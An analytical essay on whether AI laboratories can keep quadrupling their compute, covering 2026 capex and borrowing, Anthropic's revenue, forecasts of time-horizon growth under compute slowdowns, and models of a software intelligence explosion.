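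One year of spending can't refute a forecast for 2035, especially since the longest delays should come only when laboratories need new chip factories. But companies are committing to the next stage before they see results. *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that at the end of September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services and had another $152 billion in future leases and other obligations. Companies that commit years ahead can start several stages at once, which shortens the total delay but makes a mistake far more expensive.

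The evidence on construction times is mixed. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but it should now have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. They also acknowledged that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years. However, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

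Longer lead times slow the growth of a laboratory's total compute before they slow the growth of its training runs. In 2025, Edelman and Ho thought that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of the total compute.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Laboratories can also expand their compute faster than chip production grows for a while, by taking over chips that now do other work. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to serve cloud customers or to select the posts and advertisements people see. Google, for example, expected just over half of its AI compute to go to its cloud business in 2026.

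If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadrupled their compute while the world total tripled, their joint share would rise from between 15% and 20% to between 20% and 27% by the end of 2026. If it were 25% by then, and they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the recent pace of chip sales, their share would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year. It would reach 40% after one year, 64% after two and just over 100% after three, at the end of 2029.

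They would have trouble getting more chips well before that. Other companies need chips for search and advertising, and You notes that long-term contracts tie up much of the supply. If the two laboratories could get at most 60% of the total, they would reach that share before the end of 2028.

Taking chips from other users also costs more. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and You thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. That increase cancels most of a year's improvement in price-performance.

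Once their share stops rising, the two companies can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world total quadruples too. If chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, the industry would have to spend about 2.9 times as much each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $8 trillion in 2029 and $23 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of world output.

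If spending stopped rising, the world's stock of chips would still grow faster than 1.4 times a year for a while. A stock that had been growing 2.5 times a year would grow 1.8 times in the first year of flat spending, 1.6 times in the second and 1.5 times in the third, assuming nobody retires old chips. A freeze in spending in 2028 would therefore take until the early 2030s to have its full effect.

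### Spending and borrowing in 2026

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most investment in AI infrastructure:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
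|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP during the boom of the late 1990s. The percentages are approximate because these companies also spend money outside the United States and on things other than AI.

Spending was still accelerating in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, and their forecasts for the full year add up to $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald.

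Analysts expect spending to grow more slowly in 2027. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese companies will spend more than $1.5 trillion, up 60% from 2026, after growth of 106% that year, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. For the four largest American companies, the average forecast is $1.04 trillion, about 40% more than in 2026, according to the investment bank Jefferies in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, spending growth of 40% to 60% would buy 2 to 2.2 times as much new computing power, somewhat less than the recent 2.5 times. These forecasts may be too low. The four companies' spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to about $730 billion in October, and TrendForce had earlier predicted growth of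 only 50% for 2027.

Even growth of 50% a year can't last very long. If the five companies' capex grew at that rate after 2027 and the US economy grew 3% a year, their capex would exceed 10% of US GDP in 2030.

Together, the companies can no longer pay for this out of current earnings. In their most recent quarter, the five spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. Bank of America estimates the gap between their cash and spending could reach about $163 billion in 2027. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta $95 billion, according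 to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

Companies this profitable can manage a gap of this size, but their investors have become nervous. The four largest lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their third-quarter results. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut in capex within six months. Jefferies reported that investors were demanding more compensation for the risk of lending to companies. Its strategist Christopher Wood thought the spending race might peak in 2026 or at least pause. Oracle expects its own capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall.

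Hock Tan, the head of Broadcom, said at a conference in Singapore on 12 October that capital could become the industry's biggest constraint, as wallstreet-online's *Intel und Broadcom schlagen Alarm* reports. He thought the memory shortage might ease within a year and the wafer shortage by 2028 or 2029. At the same conference, Lip-Bu Tan, the head of Intel, also worried about the cost of capital and said companies would have to prove that their AI investments paid off. Neither expected a downturn soon. Hock Tan thought demand for computing would exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030, though demand could weaken if more capable models disappointed users.

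He also claimed that most companies using AI "cannot find any return on investment", according to The Business Times' *‘Wasting money, spending tokens’*. That hasn't yet reduced demand. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed technology executives at 180 large US companies between May and July 2026, and 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year. None planned a cut, though many expected to wait years for a payoff.

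### Whether AI revenue can pay for the next round

Budgets can keep growing if each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next. Anthropic is the strongest example so far. The prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That was 14 times as much as a year earlier, while its compute bill rose 3.8-fold. Compute therefore fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

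Anthropic made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is misleading because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's own value. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. For now, revenue is paying for most of the growth.

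Growth in compute spending is hard to sustain because the sums become so large. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the first. That is $24 billion a year, so a rate of roughly $40 billion a year seems plausible by the end of 2026. The table projects that figure forward along two paths. On the first, spending quadruples every year, close to its recent growth. On the second, the amount of computing quadruples every year but its price falls by a factor of 1.4, so spending multiplies by 2.9. Both paths assume that compute stays at 55% of revenue.

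| Year-end | Bill quadruples | Revenue needed | Computing quadruples | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion | $73 billion | $40 billion | $73 billion |
| 2027 | $160 billion | $290 billion | $114 billion | $210 billion |
| 2028 | $640 billion | $1.2 trillion | $330 billion | $590 billion |
| 2029 | $2.6 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $930 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2030 | $10.2 trillion | $18.6 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $4.8 trillion |

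If Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupled every year for four years, it would exceed $10 trillion a year, about a third of current US GDP. Even on the cheaper path, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $4.8 trillion. Seven large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, together took in $645 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to LaC News24. That is about $2.6 trillion a year, a little over half of what Anthropic alone would need.

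The figures for 2027 look reachable for a company whose revenue has just grown 14-fold in a year. Those for 2028 would put Anthropic among the largest companies in the world, which is hard to imagine but not absurd. To reach the figures for later years, AI would have to replace a substantial part of the economy's paid work or create a lot of new output. Spending all its revenue on compute instead of 55% would gain Anthropic only about seven months on the cheaper path.

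Anthropic's contracts also suggest slower growth. Estimates of its spending commitments range from $441 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) to up to $807 billion in a New York Times tally, which includes agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. The larger sum covers about ten years, so it averages $81 billion a year, only twice the estimated rate for the end of 2026. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more. He also notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter, though he thinks it has probably picked up since.

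New shareholders could pay for part of another round. The IPO could raise as much as $100 billion, which would nearly cover the 2027 compute bill on the cheaper path. But investor enthusiasm can change quickly. In October some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

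OpenAI seems to have less room to increase its spending on compute. Hock Tan put its annualised revenue at $50 billion, although Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September. The company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

The cloud companies' revenue is growing fast too. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of that money comes from Anthropic, which rents computing from both companies and has both as investors. If the laboratories' customers stopped spending, cloud revenue would fall too.

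### What the investment assumes about growth

Wachter and Wachter turn the problem around and calculate how productive AI must be for the planned investment to break even. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector. If productivity doubles, it pays to own twice as many data centres. The calculation has three steps:

1. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If equipment lasts about four years and this sum only replaced what wore out, they owned $620 billion worth of it.
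2. From 2024 to 2027 they will invest $2,452 billion. Part of this again replaces old equipment, and the rest is enough to expand the stock to 2.7 times its former size: (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7.
3. So the productivity of the AI sector must also have risen about 2.7-fold, or the investment will lose money.

This shows what managers must believe if they are investing sensibly, but they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which telecommunications companies built for demand that didn't come. They also note that each company may be building for a market it expects to dominate, when only some of them can. The investment boom is therefore poor evidence that the revenue will follow.

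Wachter and Wachter then consider what happens if productivity makes further jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of a jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty rather than estimating it from data.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
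| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $0.4 trillion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3.2 trillion |

If no further jump comes, investment falls to less than half of its 2027 level, even though AI has by then added 5% to GDP. Investment was high only because companies were building up their stock of equipment, and afterwards they just have to replace what wears out. With one more jump, investment stays close to its 2027 level.

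With two jumps, investment rises to about three times the 2027 level, which roughly matches the forecast of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". But to quadruple the world's compute every year, spending must almost triple each year. An economy that AI had made 58% larger by 2030 would support one such increase after 2027, and the next would take yearly investment to about $9 trillion.

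## What slower compute growth would do to AI capabilities

If budgets for compute stop multiplying, compute will grow by a factor of perhaps 1.4 a year instead of 4. How much that would slow AI depends on how compute turns into abilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that the growth of time horizons slows in proportion to the growth of compute. Growth rates here are measured on a log scale, so a fall from a factor of 4 a year to a factor of 2 counts as a halving.

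### From compute to time horizons

Their model has two equations. The first turns effective compute into a time horizon:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a laboratory uses for experiments. A positive λ means that more experiments bring faster progress. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% improvement in the algorithms takes more experiments than the last. Economists use the same equation for research in general.

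The result follows in four steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until the two grow equally fast. If it grows more slowly, progress slows down until they match. In the long run, algorithms therefore grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute.
2. Suppose a laboratory always splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Then both grow at the same rate, g, and effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) × g.
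3. Time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if a tenfold increase in effective compute always lengthened the time horizon by the same factor. F is then a power law, Y ∝ (A × C)^γ.
4. The time horizon therefore grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g. Everything except g is constant, so if g halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too.

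From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. If compute growth fell from 4x to 1.4x a year, the doubling time would lengthen by a factor of ln 4 / ln 1.4, or 4.1, to about 29 months. Going from week-long to month-long tasks requires about two doublings, which would take almost five years instead of 14 months.

The second equation leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix, using estimates for OpenAI in which staff have two-thirds of the weight in research and their number grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is bigger for a sharper slowdown. If compute grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year and the staff kept growing as before, the same formula would have the time horizon doubling about every 20 months instead of every 29. But Whitfill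 and colleagues think hiring may well slow along with compute, since the same investment pays for both.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

The model depends on F being a power law. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in compute but not in algorithms. They measured the time horizons of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated those of the Qwen models from benchmark scores. If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

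A single slope roughly fits all 30 data points, explaining about 91% of the variation that remains after allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks (R² = 0.906). But the trend flattens for the largest models, which do worse than this slope predicts.

One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had the least text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model. This improved the fit to 0.949. The slope, γ, is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long.

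Some flattening remained, and a curve that allows for it fits slightly better than the straight line, with an R² of 0.972. Under the straight line, a slowdown in compute growth delays AI that can do week-long tasks by two years, but under the curve it delays it by seven. Two model families are too few to choose between the line and the curve. Both families also predate the boom in reasoning models, so they can't show whether the same slope applies to models that get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

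The same data imply that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3. But the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as the press reported it in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that computing power per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

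With slower compute growth, AI would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% success seven years later than on the simple trend.

The higher-reliability milestone is delayed more because AI is further from reaching it when compute growth slows. In the example above, each doubling that remains at that point takes 29 months instead of 7, a delay of 22 months. A milestone two doublings further away would therefore be delayed by another 44 months.

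Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is mainly an illustration, and OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. If the higher spending leads to more compute growth before the slowdown, the delays would be considerably shorter. A tenfold increase in compute takes almost seven years at 1.4 times a year, so a company that achieved an extra tenfold increase before its budget leveled off would reach the later milestones almost seven years sooner.

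### Time horizons have grown faster than the model allows

METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was still about seven months (196 days) when measured from 2019, but it was 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024.

Compute growth can't account for a doubling time of 89 days. If a seven-month doubling time corresponds to compute growing fourfold a year, an 89-day doubling time would require compute to grow about 21-fold a year. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew only about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

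Part of the change comes from how METR measures time horizons. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks raised some recent models' estimates, including GPT-5's by 55%. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The newest models are especially hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, its predecessor's 5.3 hours would have grown to about 6.8 by then, which is inside the interval. Still, even the 109 days measured with the old tasks is far below seven months, so measurement can't explain most of the change.

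The change in training methods is a more likely explanation. Reinforcement learning grew from a small part of training to the largest, and it works best on the kind of task METR uses, where a program can check the result. If this was a one-time gain, the old relationship between compute and progress could return from a higher starting point. Otherwise, each unit of compute now produces more progress than before. The table applies the proportional rule to both cases.

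| Doubling time while compute grows 4× a year | If compute growth falls to 2.5× | If compute growth falls to 1.4× |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 11 months | 29 months |
| 4 months (recent estimates) | 6 months | 16 months |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 4 months | 12 months |

On the four-month trend, AI would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability in late 2028, before a slowdown starting in 2029 could delay them. The slowdown would delay year-long tasks from late 2029 to about mid-2032. The original forecast used the same rule but found a much larger effect, a seven-year delay for month-long tasks.

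AI's contribution to research is another possible cause of the acceleration. The model excludes this by assuming that compute is the only input to research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers had access to much of Anthropic's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

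This apparently strong evidence against proportionality has two weaknesses. First, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Second, the model of Whitfill and colleagues is driven by experiments as well as training compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong reason to expand its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's figure of about 80%.

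### Whether algorithms can improve without larger models

In Whitfill's model, slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress because researchers can run fewer experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a second connection between compute and algorithmic progress: some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs.

They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. They trained small models with and without important innovations from those years, and found that these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other published work that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold gain, so the combined gain would be under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

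Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. In experiments, the transformer's advantage increased with compute, from modest in small models to very large in the biggest ones. Extrapolating this trend to larger runs accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold.

Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may depend on training runs getting larger. If so, that progress would weaken as soon as growth in compute slowed, even if people kept finding new ideas at the same rate. An estimate of 3 times a year for algorithmic progress would then be too optimistic if compute grew slowly, and 1.5 times might be closer. The evidence is less clear for the methods of the past few years, because one exceptional change from 2017 dominates the result, the large-scale figures are extrapolations, and the period studied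 ends before reasoning models appeared.

In some models, progress is much less sensitive to a slowdown in compute growth. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the pace of progress depends on the amount of research compute rather than on how fast it grows. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace at any given level of capability. The paper assumes that compute doubles every six months, which alone would double the pace every year. If compute grew by only a factor of 1.4 a year, the pace would still rise by about 18% a year, so progress would never be slower than when the slowdown began.

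The two models differ mainly on whether ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, they get harder to find fast enough to use up the benefit of additional compute, so constant growth in compute produces only constant growth in time horizons. In the other model's main calibration, research gets easier as AI improves. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast once AI surpasses the best human scientists as when AI first automated machine-learning engineering.

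The steady seven-month trend up to 2025 fits Whitfill's assumption better, because a pace that doubled every year would have made it curve upwards. But the second model starts only when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so earlier data can't refute it.

### Ord's case for poor returns

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow even if compute keeps growing for a while, because he thinks each way of using more compute gives poor returns. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that every halving of a language model's remaining prediction error takes about a million times as much compute. At that rate, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the error.

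But a small drop in prediction error can come with a large gain in ability. By the same rule, the 10,000-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would have removed only 37% of the error, yet GPT-4 is far more capable than GPT-2, which could write only rudimentary text. The Llama and Qwen results also show better gains from added compute when ability is measured by the length of tasks a model can complete.

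Ord's argument about thinking time is harder to answer. A developer pays most of the cost of pre-training once, but pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training with longer thinking makes each use ten times as expensive. Suppose transformative AI needs two more jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much compute. If longer thinking had to supply both jumps, an AI worker that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

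Reinforcement learning also teaches a model much less than pre-training does with the same amount of computing. In pre-training, the model gets a correction after every word, but in reinforcement learning it may have to write a long solution before it gets a single mark. Ord estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves results about as much as tripling the thinking time. Developers could still gain a lot from reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the training budget, because large increases added little to the total.

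That is why Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026 and noticeable slowing from 2027. He thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and roughly another tenfold after that with the compute companies already had. Reinforcement learning now uses most of the training compute, so the first tenfold increase is over.

Wiblin replied in the same interview that people who were pessimistic about AI progress as a whole had mostly been wrong, because the companies found other things to scale. That could happen again, but the companies found reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer while their compute was growing rapidly.

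Falling costs are a better answer to the point about thinking time. If the cost of a given level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the $10,000 worker would cost $1 within four to six years. Ord agrees that such systems would get cheaper, and he thinks their spread through the economy would depend on how quickly costs fell rather than on when a company finished training them. But costs fall because chips and algorithms improve, and slower growth in inputs would probably hold back algorithms too.

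By November 2026, progress had not visibly slowed on tasks that a program can check. METR added much longer tasks in its latest update and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

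Ord had argued that reinforcement learning mainly improves models on tasks with checkable answers, so benchmarks would increasingly overstate what the models can do. The update supports this argument. His forecast of slower progress from 2027 is still unresolved. It concerns the returns to compute rather than its supply, so it could come true while the laboratories' budgets are still growing.

### How long a slowdown would take to show

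Capabilities wouldn't slow as soon as compute did. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* gives two reasons. Laboratories need time to learn how to use a much larger training system, including how to keep training runs from failing and where to get the data. Researchers can also keep finding better algorithms with the chips they have, and the returns from those experiments shrink only gradually.

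The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff today, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its present rate. One reason for the delay is that companies growing this fast use their people and chips less carefully than they could. Without constant expansion to manage, they would have time to get more out of both.

Whitfill and colleagues' equations also imply a delay, but they leave it out of their forecasts because they expect it to last only months while compute is growing fast. If experimental compute has been growing at rate g and then stops growing, the pace of algorithmic progress halves after 1/(λ × g) years. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and λ is 1, that takes about nine months. A delay of two or three years would require a λ of roughly 0.3, meaning that ten times the experiments only double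 the pace of progress. Their forecasts depend on the ratio of λ to β, so they don't show which delay is right.

The effect that Gundlach and colleagues found would come sooner, because it depends on the size of each training run and not on past experiments. But the world's stock of chips would keep growing quickly for a few years after spending levelled off, which would soften the slowdown in compute growth itself.

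The commenter expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress won't be obviously much slower until around 2031 or 2032. This estimate deliberately excludes what the compute slowdown itself would show about AI capabilities. If companies stopped expanding because revenue from their models couldn't pay for further expansion, that would be evidence about the models' abilities as early as 2029.

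## Whether automated research could replace growing inputs

If compute grows more slowly, AI progress can keep its pace only if something else speeds up research, and the obvious candidate is AI itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the theory in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI can do every part of AI research and that the amount of computing hardware stays fixed from then on. They call it a software intelligence explosion if progress still accelerates through better software alone.

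Most analysts expect a slowdown in which compute still grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Holding hardware fixed is a harsher condition, but it isolates what AI researchers could do without more chips.

There would be many automated researchers. A laboratory with enough chips to train a leading model can then use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and in 2025 Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. The copies might be slow at first. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later improvements would reduce the computation needed to run them. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guess that automation might cut this to a month or two.

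### The feedback condition

Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The compute-only model of time horizons has an equation for this, which needs one more input, labour:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

As before, A is the level of the algorithms, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, E is the compute used for experiments, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. The other symbols are:

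- **L** is research labour, whether human or AI.
- **α** is the weight of labour compared with compute, between 0 and 1. At α = 2/3, 1% more labour helps twice as much as 1% more compute.
- **λ** measures how well extra effort adds up. At λ = 1, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. Below 1, it less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.

The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

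1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to A^(−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ.
2. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, L rises in proportion to A. An improvement that halves the compute each copy needs lets the laboratory run twice as many copies. This assumes that models get cheaper to run as fast as they get cheaper to train.
3. E is constant, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(αλ−β).
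4. If αλ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as algorithms improve, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, progress is exponential. If αλ is smaller, progress slows down.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−αλ) times as long as the one before. A now triples every year, so it doubles in 7.6 months. Suppose automation cuts the first doubling to three months, and that α is 2/3 and λ is 0.75, so αλ is 0.5. The table compares an easier and a harder case.

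| Doubling of A | β = 0.3 (progress accelerates) | β = 0.7 (progress slows) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 2nd | 2.6 months | 3.4 months |
| 5th | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 10th | 0.9 months | 10.4 months |
| All ten together | 17 months | 61 months |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. In the accelerating case, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 23 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration before then. In the slowing case, a thousandfold improvement takes five years, compared with 6.3 years at today's rate, and the pace falls below today's only after about two and a half years. Automation can therefore bring a long period of faster progress even if the feedback is too weak to sustain it.

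### How strong the feedback might be

Eth and Davidson express the condition as a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the equation above, r corresponds to λ/β if labour is the only input, and to αλ/β if compute also matters but stays fixed.

They collected estimates of r from several fields. The first five come from Epoch AI, and only the first has a range in their report.

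| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training computer-vision models | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Computer vision is the most relevant of these, because it uses the same kind of neural networks as language models. Epoch AI's preliminary internal work suggested that r is at least as high for language models. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough. It is an efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer-science graduates.

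Eth and Davidson raise these estimates to about 1 to 4 because the estimates leave out improvements made after training and gains in what models can do, each of which might double r. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of compute for their experiments. All these adjustments are judgement calls, and the final range extends well above and below 1.

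The equation can be used to estimate the correction for compute. Epoch AI measured research effort in computer vision by counting researchers. If compute for experiments had grown at the same rate as the number of researchers, the estimate of 1.4 would measure λ/β. Multiplying it by labour's weight of two-thirds gives 0.93 for the case where compute is fixed, with a range from 0.5 to 1.6. If compute grew faster than the number of researchers, the correction should be larger. The best available estimate is therefore slightly below the threshold for acceleration, but too uncertain to rule acceleration out.

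In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) also think experts disagree mainly because they lack strong evidence. They consider both the data and the models used so far flawed.

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, so Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the distance to it as a separate unknown, along with r and the initial speed-up. Eth and Davidson think the limit could be far away, because the first AI to automate research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up.

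### Experiments that labour can't replace

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute. The equation may understate this problem because, in it, labour can make up for missing compute without limit. At α = 2/3, a laboratory that lost half its experimental compute would need only 41% more labour to keep its pace, however little compute it had left.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 1, the equation above applies. When σ is above 1, abundant labour can largely replace compute, and the condition for acceleration loosens from αλ > β to λ > β. When σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research however much labour there is, so progress on fixed compute can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

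Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the laboratories responded by using far more compute per employee, so the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

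That calculation treats every unit of compute as equally useful, even though testing an idea on a leading model takes more compute as the models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments the size of a leading training run a laboratory could afford. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ then dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

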